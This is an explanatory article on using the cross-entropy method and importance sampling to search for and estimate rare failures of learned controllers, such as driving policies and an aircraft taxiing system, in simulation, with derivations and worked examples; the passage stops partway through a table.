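# The cross-entropy method as a search for failures of learned controllers in simulation

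## What does a failure search look for, and why is it hard?

The cross-entropy method is a sampling algorithm from rare-event simulation, the branch of statistics that deals with events too infrequent to study by waiting for them. Engineers use it, among other things, to find situations in which an automated machine with a learned controller fails. A learned controller is a program, produced wholly or partly by training, that chooses the machine's actions, such as a neural network that steers a car. Testers connect the controller to a simulator, change the surroundings from one simulation to the next, and look for crashes. A decent controller seldom crashes, so most simulations produce no failures. The cross-entropy method is attractive because it adapts its sampling as results come in.

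Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and a tester can replay them at will. There is also reason to think that learned controllers have failures worth finding. *SPHINX* (2026), a work on generating driving scenarios, reports that many learned driving policies still show systematic weaknesses in rare, ambiguous or adversarial traffic. (A driving policy is the rule that turns what a car senses into steering and speed.)

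### A driving policy on a simulated highway

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that contains every part of the problem. The test simulates about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with six vehicles. The policy under test drives one, and neural networks trained to imitate human drivers drive the other five. The paper covers two policies, one that senses the road by lidar (laser range-finding) and one that steers from rendered camera images. One complete simulation is called a run, and the effort a search takes is measured by the number of runs.

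The scenario parameters, written together as x, are the quantities that change from run to run. Here they were the starting position, heading and speed of the vehicles, plus 404 weights in the network that drives the surrounding cars, so changing x could also make those cars drive more aggressively. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), sampling-based testing generally leaves the choice of parameters to the user. If fog is not among them, the search cannot find a fault that only occurs in fog.

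The base distribution, P₀, describes how often each x should occur in real use. O'Kelly and colleagues assumed the part of P₀ that covers starting conditions. For instance, initial speeds lay between 10 and 20 metres per second, with middle values more likely. They learned the part that covers driver behaviour from US government recordings of highway traffic.

Each run then gets a safety score f(x), which falls as the run becomes more dangerous. The score in this test was the minimum time to collision. At any instant, the time to collision with another vehicle is

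TTC = −r / ṙ

where r is the distance to that vehicle and ṙ is the rate at which the distance changes. If the gap is 20 m and shrinking by 10 m every second, ṙ is −10 and the time to collision is 2 seconds. The score of the run is the smallest such value over all surrounding vehicles and all moments. A run fails when f(x) ≤ γ, where γ is a threshold that the tester picks; in these experiments it ranged from 0.14 to 0.25 seconds.

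Failures defined by time to collision do not correspond exactly to crashes. O'Kelly and colleagues measured distance from the centre of the tested car, so two cars can touch while the time to collision is still above zero. Their published recordings include a crash and a non-crash that both scored 0.23 seconds. Sideswipes scored lower than front or rear collisions because a car's sides are closer to its centre than its bumpers are. A search that minimises this score will therefore favour sideswipes, whether or not the tester cares about them most.

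### Why testers leave the controller closed

The search described so far deliberately avoids looking inside the controller. This is black-box testing, which supplies inputs and observes outputs. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its internals are unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Formal verification instead works from a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists, which is a much stronger result, but it scales badly. Corso and colleagues note that analysts can verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large.

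O'Kelly and colleagues add an objection that faster computers would not remove: to verify that a car drives correctly, someone must first define correct driving. In their example, a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that was correct depends on who else the car endangered and on what the rules forbid. They also point out that manufacturers increasingly buy components whose internals they cannot inspect, and that flaws often arise at the interfaces between components, which is a reason to test the whole car at once.

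A black-box search can find a failure, but it cannot prove that none exists, because it runs only finitely many simulations over a continuous parameter space.

### Three different tasks

"Find the failures" can mean several things. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, which look like this in terms of the score f, the threshold γ and the base density p₀:

- Falsification: find any x such that f(x) ≤ γ.
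- Most-likely failure analysis: find the x that maximises p₀(x), subject to f(x) ≤ γ.
- Failure probability estimation: compute p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ), the chance that a run drawn from the base distribution fails.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a single scenario parameter x follows a standard normal distribution, and the controller fails whenever x is at least 4 or at most −5. A falsifier succeeds if it returns x = 6. The most likely failure is x = 4, where the base density is about 22,000 times higher than at x = 6. The failure probability is about 3.2 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the upper failure region. The lower region contributes about 3 in 10 million, and neither of the first two answers reveals that region.

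Falsification suits a developer who wants a bug to fix. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), however, it tends to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. The failure it finds may also be unrealistic or extremely unlikely. Practitioners interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) complained that search methods can produce such scenarios, and two of them wanted the search to account for how likely a scenario is to occur.

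Estimation answers that complaint, and it is the task that matters for certification. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that it also covers the other two tasks, since estimating the probability turns up failures along the way, and the likeliest can be picked out from them. This seems right, but estimation depends much more on the base distribution P₀ than falsification does. A dangerous scenario found under a wrong P₀ is still dangerous, but p will be wrong, as O'Kelly and colleagues concede.

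### Scores made from written requirements

Minimum time to collision suits only one requirement, avoiding collisions. Testers often write other requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that vary over time. They then score each run by its robustness, a number that measures how strongly the run satisfies or violates the requirement.

The calculation follows fixed rules. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives a condition v ≥ ε the value v − ε and a condition v ≤ ε the value ε − v. Two conditions joined by "and" get the smaller of their values, and two joined by "or" get the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

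Take the requirement "at every moment, the gap to the car ahead is at least 10 m or the closing speed is at most 2 m/s". Suppose the tested car approaches at a steady 8 m/s and brakes during the third second, hard in one run and less hard in another, and suppose the simulator records the state once a second:

| Time | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap − 10 | 2 − closing speed | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
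| 0 s | 30 | 8 | 20 | −6 | 20 |
| 1 s | 22 | 8 | 12 | −6 | 12 |
| 2 s | 14 | 8 | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| 3 s, hard braking | 9.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 s, weaker braking | 8 | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

"Or" takes the larger value in each row, and "always" takes the smallest of those over the run. The hard-braking run scores 1 and the other scores −2. According to a theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), a run with positive robustness satisfies the requirement and a run with negative robustness violates it, so the natural threshold is γ = 0.

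The sign of the robustness value is reliable, but its size is less so because the example compares metres with metres per second. Restating the speed limit in kilometres per hour changes the score of the same hard-braking run from 1 to 3.6. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate robustness in this way, and that the usual remedy, rescaling each variable by its range, requires ranges the tester may not know.

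### What pass or fail leaves out

Even if we only want to know whether the car crashed, the search needs a graded score to guide it before it finds the first crash.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard failures can be to find. It tested a commercial truck planner while another vehicle cut in ahead and random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The planner selects paths by a hierarchy of rules and refines them by numerical optimisation, so it is not a learned controller in the full sense, but the search problem is the same. Warner and colleagues drew 2,000 runs from their noise model, which took 26 hours, and saw no collisions. A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of runs in the same kind of testing, so judging search methods on easy targets can be misleading.

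With pass or fail as the only output, the 2,000 runs in those 26 hours all gave the same result, a pass, so the tester has no basis for choosing the next run. A graded score ranks the same runs by how close they came to failure, and a search can then try more runs similar to the closest ones. When Warner and colleagues later drew 300 runs from a sampler they had trained on the least safe runs, they counted nine collisions and ten near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds without contact. A pass-or-fail result would have been the same for those ten near misses as for the 281 uneventful runs.

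The search assumes that scenarios with low robustness scores tend to lie near failures. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) gives this partial support by proving that, under a mild condition on the requirement, a small change in the recorded signals makes only a small change in robustness. But a tester changes the scenario parameters, which affect the signals only through the simulator and the controller. If a slightly different starting speed makes the controller swerve left instead of right, the robustness score can jump.

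### What it costs to just count

The plainest way to estimate p is naive Monte Carlo: draw N runs from the base distribution, count the failures and divide by N. Each run is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of N independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/N. Take the square root to get the typical error, then divide by p to express it as a share of the thing being estimated:

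relative error ≈ √((1 − p) / (Np))

For small p the numerator is close to 1, so a relative error of ε takes N ≈ 1/(pε²) runs. With p = 1 in 100,000 and ε = 10%, that is 100,000 × 100, or 10 million runs. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a work on estimating rare failures of AI models, gives the same figure. Since Np is the expected number of failures, the relative error is about one over the square root of the number of failures seen, and 10% accuracy takes about a hundred failures.

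The formula fits real data well. In one experiment, O'Kelly and colleagues made 1.3 million naive runs with the lidar policy and estimated a failure probability of 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1 in a million. That is a relative error of 25%, which the formula predicts for about 16 failures. With 100,000 runs, they estimated 20 in a million, which corresponds to two failures, with a standard error of 14 in a million.

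The truck simulations of Warner and colleagues took about 47 seconds each. At that rate, 10 million runs, one after another, would take 15 years, whereas they might be manageable at a millisecond each. Running them in parallel shortens the wait, but the computers still cost money.

Seeing one failure takes far fewer runs than measuring how probable failure is. The chance that N naive runs contain at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or roughly 1 − e^(−Np). At p = 1 in 100,000, 100,000 runs give a 63% chance of seeing a failure, and 300,000 runs give a 95% chance. Estimating p with 10% relative error takes 10 million runs, about thirty times as many. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, apply the same exponential law to real roads. They use New York taxis as a benchmark, at 134 million miles per critical crash. They put the minimum test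 at about three times that distance, or roughly 400 million miles, and call such lengths optimistic.

A claim that a method needs fewer runs is incomplete unless it specifies the task, because a falsifier may stop at the first failure, while an estimator has to continue until it has found enough failures to make its estimate.

### Searching without feedback

Three simple strategies serve as the usual yardsticks for anything cleverer.

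Random search draws each scenario parameter from a chosen distribution. If that is the base distribution, random search is the same as naive Monte Carlo. Drawing uniformly over the allowed ranges instead tests improbable scenarios more often, but the share of failing runs no longer estimates p.

Grid search picks a few values for each parameter and runs every combination. It is thorough and easy to explain, but it becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. In the highway test, each of the five surrounding cars has four starting quantities, which makes 20 parameters. Trying only two values for each takes 2²⁰ runs, just over a million, without varying how those cars drive. A grid can also miss a failure region narrower than its spacing.

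Halton sampling uses a fixed sequence of points that fills the space more evenly than random draws do. To get values for the first parameter, the tester writes each run's number in base 2 and mirrors its digits behind the binary point, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on. The second parameter uses base 3 (1/3, 2/3, 1/9, ...), and each further parameter uses a new base that shares no factor with the others. In two dimensions, the first three points are (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3) and (3/4, 1/9). The tester then scales the points to the parameters' real ranges. One measure of evenness is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball that fits in the space without containing a point. *Paracosm* (2019), a tool for testing driving systems, produced much lower dispersion with Halton points than with random ones in a pedestrian-crossing test.

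Even when the points are evenly spread, a tester should still expect to need something like 100,000 of them to hit a failure region that fills a hundred-thousandth of the parameter space. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (2023) classes Halton sampling as passive because it takes no feedback from the simulator. The random and grid searches described here are passive for the same reason, so a run that narrowly misses a crash has no influence on the choice of the next point.

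## How does the cross-entropy method concentrate the search?

The cross-entropy method uses near misses to guide later runs. The tester draws a batch of runs from a sampling distribution, keeps the share with the lowest safety scores (the elite fraction), refits the distribution to those runs, and draws the next batch from the refitted distribution. If most of the worst runs in the first batch had a fast car cutting in close, the second batch will contain more runs like that.

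Many search heuristics do something similar, but the cross-entropy method derives its refitting rule from a statistical argument about the best distribution to sample from. The same argument provides a way to correct for the deliberate bias in the runs when estimating the failure probability.

### Where the method came from

Reuven Rubinstein's *Optimization of computer simulation models with rare events* (1997) starts from rare events such as backlogs in an inventory system where they must be extremely improbable. One can study these backlogs by simulating under altered conditions that make them common and then correcting for the alteration, but a badly chosen alteration gives very unstable answers. Rubinstein therefore split the work into two stages. The first estimates good parameters for the sampling distribution, and the second uses them.

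According to *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005), this early work used the parameters that minimised the variance of the final estimate. Rubinstein soon found that a simpler criterion, cross-entropy, could serve the same purpose and also solve optimisation problems, as he set out in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Combinatorial and Continuous Optimization* (1999). The two uses are related because finding the best solution by random sampling can be a very rare event. For example, a random route through fifty cities is very unlikely to be the shortest, so a sampler that has learned to produce the shortest route often has solved the problem.

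Testers later adopted the method. Corso and colleagues list applications to aircraft collision avoidance systems and autonomous vehicles. It was still in use in 2025, when *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* used a version with a Gaussian (bell-curve) sampling distribution as the baseline for a newer failure generator.

### Correcting for a biased sampler

Suppose the tester draws runs from a density q that makes failures more common than the base density p₀ does. The fraction of runs that fail would then overstate the failure probability p. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each run by its likelihood ratio, w(x) = p₀(x) / q(x). If q produces one kind of foggy run twenty times as often as p₀ does, each failure of that kind counts as a twentieth of a failure.

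To see why this works, write 1{f(x) ≤ γ} for a quantity that equals 1 if run x fails and 0 if it passes. Then

p = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p₀(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} w(x) q(x) dx

because multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing. The second integral is an average over runs from q, so N such runs give an estimate of it:

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ 1{f(xᵢ) ≤ γ} w(xᵢ)

This estimate is right on average for any q that gives positive density to every failure possible under p₀. If q never samples fog, for example, the estimate leaves out the failures that happen in fog and is too low on average, no matter how many simulations the tester runs.

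An estimate that is right on average can still vary widely from one set of runs to the next. This happens when a few failures carry enormous weights and the rest carry tiny ones, because the estimate then depends on whether the sample includes the heavily weighted failures. The choice of q therefore determines how many runs the tester needs.

### The ideal sampler

There is a best possible choice, and it has a simple formula:

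q*(x) = 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p₀(x) / p

The distribution q* is the base distribution p₀ restricted to failures, and it keeps them in the same proportions as in real use. Every run drawn from q* has the same weight, p₀(x) / q*(x) = p, so the estimate would be exact after a single run.

The tester cannot use q* directly, because its formula contains p, the number the tester wants to find. Drawing from q* also requires knowing which scenarios fail, and with a closed controller the tester can only learn that by running them. But q* is still useful as a target for the sampling distribution, which should concentrate on failures and favour the likely ones.

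### Getting as close as a simple family allows

The method settles for an approximation. The tester picks a family of densities q(x; θ), such as bell curves with an adjustable mean and variance, and looks for the parameters θ that bring the family closest to q*. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = ∫ q*(x) ln [ q*(x) / q(x; θ) ] dx

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two densities coincide, and it becomes large when q(x; θ) is tiny somewhere q* is not. De Boer and colleagues point out that it is not a true distance, because swapping the two densities changes its value. The order used here suits the search because it penalises a sampler for giving almost no density to some failures, which would then turn up rarely and with very large weights.

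The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so D splits into ∫ q* ln q* minus ∫ q* ln q(x; θ). The first part does not depend on θ. Minimising D therefore means maximising the second integral, which, with its sign reversed, is the cross-entropy that gives the method its name. Putting in the formula for q* turns the problem into this:

choose θ to maximise ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p₀(x) ln q(x; θ) dx

The unknown p has disappeared. It only divided the whole expression by a constant, and a constant does not move the maximum. What remains is an average under the base distribution, and the tester can estimate it from runs that came from any other distribution, by the same weighting trick as before. With runs from the current sampling distribution, whose parameters are θ_old, the rule becomes:

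choose θ to maximise Σ 1{f(xᵢ) ≤ γ} wᵢ ln q(xᵢ; θ), where wᵢ = p₀(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ; θ_old)

This is weighted maximum likelihood. It fits a distribution to the failing runs in the usual way, except that run i counts wᵢ times.

For common families the answer comes out in closed form. Take a single scenario parameter and a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The part of ln q that involves μ is −(x − μ)² / (2σ²), and setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ) = 0, where the sum runs over the selected runs. Solving this, and doing the same for the variance, gives

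μ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ  and  σ² = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)² / Σ wᵢ

The new mean and variance are the weighted mean and variance of the selected runs. If there are several parameters, each with an independent bell curve, the tester repeats the calculation for each one.

For a parameter with a few separate values, such as clear, rain and fog, the new probability of fog is the total weight of the selected foggy runs divided by the total weight of all selected runs. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, derive the general rule for a large class of distributions called exponential families. The refitted distribution's averages match the weighted averages of the selected runs.

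These formulas are the main reason to prefer cross-entropy to Rubinstein's original criterion, which was to minimise the variance of the estimate. That criterion is more direct, but de Boer and colleagues note that it generally requires complicated numerical optimisation, while the cross-entropy update often needs only sums and a division.

### When the first batch contains no failure

The update sums over failing runs, but at the start there usually are none. If p is 3.17 in 100,000, a batch of 1,000 runs from the base distribution has a 97% chance of containing no failures. Every term in the sum is then zero, so every θ fits equally well and the tester has no basis for choosing a new one.

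The remedy is to start with a less demanding definition of failure. Suppose a run fails when its minimum time to collision is at most 0.2 seconds, and in the worst tenth of the first batch that minimum was at most 3 seconds. The tester temporarily uses 3 seconds as the threshold and fits the sampling distribution to those runs. The next batch is more dangerous, so its worst tenth might fall below 1.5 seconds, which becomes the new threshold. The threshold keeps falling until it reaches 0.2 seconds, and from then on the tester fits the distribution to runs that meet the original definition of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the method as a repeated fit to intermediate failure regions that become increasingly rare.

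The temporary thresholds do not have to be set in advance, because each batch's scores determine them. They rely on the assumption, familiar from robustness scores, that scenarios with low scores tend to lie near failures. Where that assumption is false, the fitted distribution concentrates the search in the wrong region.

### The algorithm, line by line

The tester fixes the family q(x; θ), the batch size N, the elite fraction ρ, a smoothing constant α between 0 and 1, and the number N₁ of final runs. The procedure for estimating p is then:

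1. Choose θ₀ so that the sampling distribution equals the base distribution, and set t = 1.
2. Draw N runs from q(x; θₜ₋₁), simulate them and sort them by safety score, lowest first.
3. Let γₜ be the score of run number ρN in that order. If this is below γ, set γₜ = γ.
4. Take all runs with f(x) ≤ γₜ, weight each by p₀(x) / q(x; θₜ₋₁), and fit new parameters θ′ to them with the closed-form updates.
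5. Move only part of the way: θₜ = αθ′ + (1 − α)θₜ₋₁.
6. If γₜ is still above γ, add 1 to t and go back to line 2.
7. Otherwise draw N₁ fresh runs from q(x; θₜ) and compute p̂ from their weights.

In the driving study by O'Kelly and colleagues, line 3 of the printed pseudocode takes the smaller of the two thresholds, but the text correctly requires γₜ to stay at or above γ. With the smaller value, the first batch would have to meet the real threshold, γ, and usually none of its samples would.

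A smaller elite fraction ρ lowers the threshold faster but leaves fewer runs for fitting the new distribution. Kroese and colleagues recommend values between 0.01 and 0.1, and O'Kelly and colleagues usually used values up to 0.2. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the fit uses 100 runs.

The batch size has to grow with the number of parameters in θ. De Boer and colleagues advise using at least some multiple of k runs to fit k parameters reliably. The highway test from the previous section has 404 neural-network weights among its scenario parameters, so a sampler with an adjustable mean for each weight needs batches of well over 404 runs, and only the elite runs contribute to the fit. For small problems, Kroese and colleagues suggest 1,000 runs per batch and 100,000 for the final estimate. A desktop computer can easily evaluate a formula that many times, but at 47 seconds per run, a single batch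 of 1,000 truck simulations takes 13 hours.

Smoothing (line 5) keeps the search from relying too heavily on a small number of runs. Suppose fog has probability 0.05 and none of the elite runs is foggy. The fitted probability of fog is then zero. Without smoothing, the search would never draw fog again, and the final estimate would omit every failure in fog. With α = 0.7, the new probability is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so the search can still draw fog. De Boer and colleagues found that values of α between 0.4 and 0.9 work best.

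A constant α does not suit every problem. Kroese, Porotsky and Rubinstein, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Continuous Multi-extremal Optimization*, found that it sometimes lets the variance shrink too quickly, so that the search settles on a poor solution. For the variance they replace α by a factor that falls from batch to batch:

βₜ = β − β(1 − 1/t)^q

Here q is a whole number, typically 5 to 10, and is unrelated to the density q. With β = 0.8 and q = 5, the factor is 0.8 in the first batch, 0.33 in the tenth and 0.08 in the fiftieth, so the variance changes less and less.

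The stopping rule in line 6 suits estimation, because no more adaptation is needed once the temporary threshold reaches the real one. The rule may never trigger if the scores stop improving, so a tester with a limited budget will also want to limit the number of batches. O'Kelly and colleagues ran a set number of batches and kept the parameters whose batch had the lowest threshold score, which they found consistently better than keeping the last ones.

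### With and without likelihood ratios

The procedure above is the estimation form of the method. The optimisation form leaves out the likelihood ratios in line 4, so every elite run counts equally. The updated Gaussian has the mean and variance of the elite runs, and the new probability of fog is the share of elite runs that had fog. The optimisation form also drops line 7, and its threshold keeps falling past γ as long as the search finds lower scores.

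An optimiser drops the ratios because it has no base distribution. De Boer and colleagues explain that its starting distribution is arbitrary, so correcting back to it would be meaningless. Kroese, Porotsky and Rubinstein recommend a very wide start, for instance a standard deviation five times the width of the range under search.

An invented example shows how much the ratios change. A tester varies only the weather, which in real use is clear 80% of the time, rainy 15% and foggy 5%. The first batch of 100 comes from those proportions, so all weights are 1, and the ten elite runs consist of three clear, four rainy and three foggy ones. Without smoothing, both forms draw the second batch with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. In that batch the ten elite runs are one clear, three rainy and six foggy:

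| Weather | Share in real use | Share in second batch | Elite runs | Weight of each | New share with ratios | New share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 30% | 1 | 2.67 | 56% | 10% |
| Rain | 15% | 40% | 3 | 0.375 | 23% | 30% |
| Fog | 5% | 30% | 6 | 0.167 | 21% | 60% |

The optimisation form moves the search towards fog, where dangerous runs are easiest to produce. The estimation form estimates how dangerous runs would divide among the three kinds of weather in real use. Because clear weather is sixteen times as common as fog, a single dangerous run in clear weather makes up 56% of the total weight here, which also shows how noisy the weighted update can be when the batch is small.

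The optimisation form therefore suits falsification, where any failure is enough. For calculating the probability of failure, the estimation form is better because it aims at q* and its last line computes p̂.

Most-likely failure analysis can use the optimisation form with a different score. Corso and colleagues keep f(x) for runs that pass and replace it with −p₀(x) for runs that fail. If γ is zero or higher, every failure then scores below every pass, and the most likely failure scores lowest. The estimation form can also help without any change, since a tester can rank the failures it finds by their base density. O'Kelly and colleagues suggest this ranking for deciding which failures to fix first.

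### A worked example

This example reuses the standard normal parameter x from the previous section's invented example but keeps only the upper failure region, x ≥ 4. The safety score is f(x) = 4 − x, the threshold is γ = 0, and about one run in 31,600 fails. The sampling distribution is normal with variance fixed at 1, so only its mean changes. The elite fraction is 0.1, there is no smoothing, and each batch is large enough to ignore sampling error.

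In the first batch, the worst tenth of runs have x ≥ 1.28 and scores of 2.72 or less. The weights are all 1, so the mean moves to the average x of these runs. The average of a standard normal variable, given that it exceeds a, is φ(a) / Q(a), where φ is the bell-curve density and Q(a) is the probability of exceeding a. For a = 1.28 this is 0.1755 / 0.1, or about 1.76.

The second batch is drawn from a bell curve centred at 1.76, and its worst tenth has x ≥ 3.04. The weights now matter because they convert the average of the elite runs into the average such runs would have under the base distribution. The same formula therefore applies with a = 3.04 and gives a new centre of 3.32. In the third batch, the worst tenth would have x ≥ 4.60, which is beyond the real threshold, so line 3 sets the cut-off at 4 and a quarter of the batch qualifies. The last update moves the centre to φ(4) / Q(4) =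 0.0001338 / 0.00003167, or 4.23.

| Batch | Mean of sampling distribution | Share of runs that fail | Elite runs have x of at least | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.003% | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| Second | 1.76 | 1.2% | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| Third | 3.32 | 25% | 4 | 4.23 |
| Final | 4.23 | 59% | | |

Three updates have raised the share of failing runs from 1 in 31,600 to about 59%. To see what this does for the estimate, we need the spread of the weighted results. For a sampling mean μ, the average squared result of a run works out as e^(μ²) × Q(4 + μ). At μ = 4.23 that is 5.5 times p², so N₁ runs give

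relative error = √((5.5 − 1) / N₁)

With 1,000 final runs, this is 6.7%. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 1/(p × 0.067²) runs for the same accuracy, which is 7 million.

The three search batches require runs in addition to the final 1,000. If each batch also had 1,000 runs, the total would be 4,000, still about 1,750 times fewer than 7 million. At 47 seconds per run, 4,000 runs would take a little over two days, and 7 million would take about ten years.

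For falsification, the gain from the same search on the same problem is much smaller, roughly a factor of 30. Naive Monte Carlo takes 31,600 runs on average to find its first failure. The cross-entropy search will probably find none in its first batch of 1,000 runs, but about one run in 80 fails in the second batch, so it typically needs somewhat more than 1,000 runs in all.

Without likelihood ratios, the mean moves by the same 1.76 in every batch, to 3.51, 5.26, 7.02 and so on. With the mean at 5.26, about 90% of runs fail, which is enough if the goal is only to find failures. But a failure at x = 5.26 is some 350 times less likely in real use than one at x = 4, and one at 7.02 is about 17 million times less likely, so the search can return the unrealistic scenarios that practitioners dislike. Estimates also get worse as the mean moves further out. With 1,000 weighted runs, the relative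 error is about 10% at a mean of 5.26 and about 62% at 7.02, because the sampler has moved past the likely failures near 4 and hardly ever draws them. Nearly all runs fail at a mean of 7.02, so a high failure rate does not show that the estimate is good.

This example favours the method because it has one parameter, one failure region and a score that falls steadily towards that region. If the lower failure region at x ≤ −5 were restored, the search would still move right and miss it. Keeping the variance fixed also helps, because refitting it too could shrink the sampling distribution to a point before the search reaches a failure.

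The method still works with a few more parameters. De Boer and colleagues estimated the probability that the shortest path through a network of five links with random lengths is at least 2. The search took five batches of 1,000 runs and the final estimate took another 100,000, which gave a probability of 1.34 in 100,000 with a relative error of 3%. Naive Monte Carlo needed 100 million runs for the same accuracy. The search raised the average length of the first link, which matters more to the result, from 0.25 to 1.69, but raised that of the third, which matters less, only from 0.10 to 0.13.

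The method's estimates can be unreliable when there are many parameters. When the sampler draws its parameters independently, the likelihood ratio of a run is a product with one factor per parameter, so small discrepancies multiply. For example, the product of 80 factors of 1.1 is about 2,000. Kroese and colleagues tested 80 biased coins, each of which lands heads 10% of the time, and estimated the chance of at least 48 heads. The true value is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. After five batches of 10,000 draws and a final 50,000, the method typically returned 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with an estimated relative error of 30%. The true value was 2.7 times the estimate, far outside that margin, and a tester who had only the method's output would not have known. Kroese and colleagues report that larger search batches, say 100,000 draws instead of 10,000, improve the estimate considerably, but drawing that many samples takes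 much more computation with a driving simulator than with coins.

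## How is the method fitted to a simulator and a controller?

The problem of the 80 biased coins came with a fixed number of parameters, but in a driving or flight test the tester chooses the number of parameters, the family of distributions to fit to them, and the score used to rank the runs. The algorithm does not change these choices, and more runs will not make up for a bad one.

### Choosing what to vary

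*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that searches over descriptions of the scene, such as the position and type of every vehicle on a road, rather than over pixels. The simulator turns each description into images, which a controller that steers by camera then reacts to. A scene description has far fewer numbers to vary than an image, and each failure is a situation that an engineer can picture.

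VerifAI's user guide, *Basic Usage*, has an example in which a car must get around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. The search varies 13 numbers, ten from continuous ranges and three with five possible values each. They include the car's cruising speed, its reaction time and the placing of the cones. Three of the 13 set the colour of the broken-down vehicle. If these stand for red, green and blue in the usual order, the ranges allow orange, brown and olive but not blue, white or black. In that case, the search could not discover that a white vehicle confuses the controller.

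Choosing the parameters' ranges takes as much thought as choosing the parameters. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a wing-mounted camera, and a hand-written controller turns the estimate into steering. They searched over six parameters: the aircraft's sideways offset, distance along the runway and heading, plus the cloud type, amount of rain and time of day.

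Fremont and colleagues first included a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it after finding that its effect was negligible. They allowed rain only with compatible clouds, and only from 25% upwards because the simulator did not seem to draw lighter rain. They also limited the starting offset to 8 m and the starting angle to 30 degrees, so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within ten seconds. Without these limits, a search that minimises the score would drift towards starts from which no controller could recover.

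### Encoding signals that change over time

A starting position is one number, but the acceleration of another car over a whole run is a curve. A common solution is to treat the curve's values at fixed moments, called control points, as scenario parameters and let the simulator fill in the values between them. For an 80-second run with a control point every two seconds, one curve takes 41 parameters.

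The spacing between points determines which events the search can produce. If the simulator joins the points with straight lines, changing a single point alters the signal for up to four seconds, so the search cannot produce a one-second tap on the brake. One-second spacing allows shorter events but requires 81 parameters. *Results on the Falsification Benchmarks* (2018), which ran search methods on standard test problems, notes that falsification also becomes easier when the inputs may change more often. But an easy violation may not be worth much. For example, a lead car might well cause a crash by alternating between full throttle and full braking several times a second, which no real driver does.

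*Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. The algorithm divides time and the signal's values more finely as the search goes on, instead of fixing the spacing in advance.

Control points are also limited in traffic because a car that follows a preset signal does not react to the car under test. In their highway test, O'Kelly and colleagues instead varied the weights of the networks driving the surrounding cars. Those cars could still respond to what happened around them, but this added 404 parameters.

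### Choosing a family of distributions

The chosen family of distributions limits the shapes the sampling distribution can take. *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method* (Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos, 2012) presents families that range from a complete partition of the input space into cells to factored distributions based on graphical models.

With a complete partition, the tester cuts the space into cells and gives each cell its own probability. This can represent any pattern coarser than the cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In the cones example, using five intervals for each of the ten continuous parameters and five values for each of the other three would give 5¹³ cells, or about 1.2 billion. A hundred elite runs would land in at most a hundred of them, and an unsmoothed refit would give every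 other cell a probability of zero.

A factored distribution is a product of smaller pieces, each of which involves only a few parameters. A graphical model specifies which parameters appear together. In a chain, for instance, each parameter depends directly only on the one before it:

q(x₁, …, x₁₃) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(x₁₃ | x₁₂)

The first factor is a list of five probabilities, and each of the other twelve is a table of 25, for 305 probabilities in all. A chain suits control points because a car's acceleration at one moment is related to its acceleration just before. The least demanding option is to drop the dependence and fit each parameter separately.

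| Family | Probabilities to fit in the cones example | Dependence between parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One cell per combination | about 1.2 billion | any |
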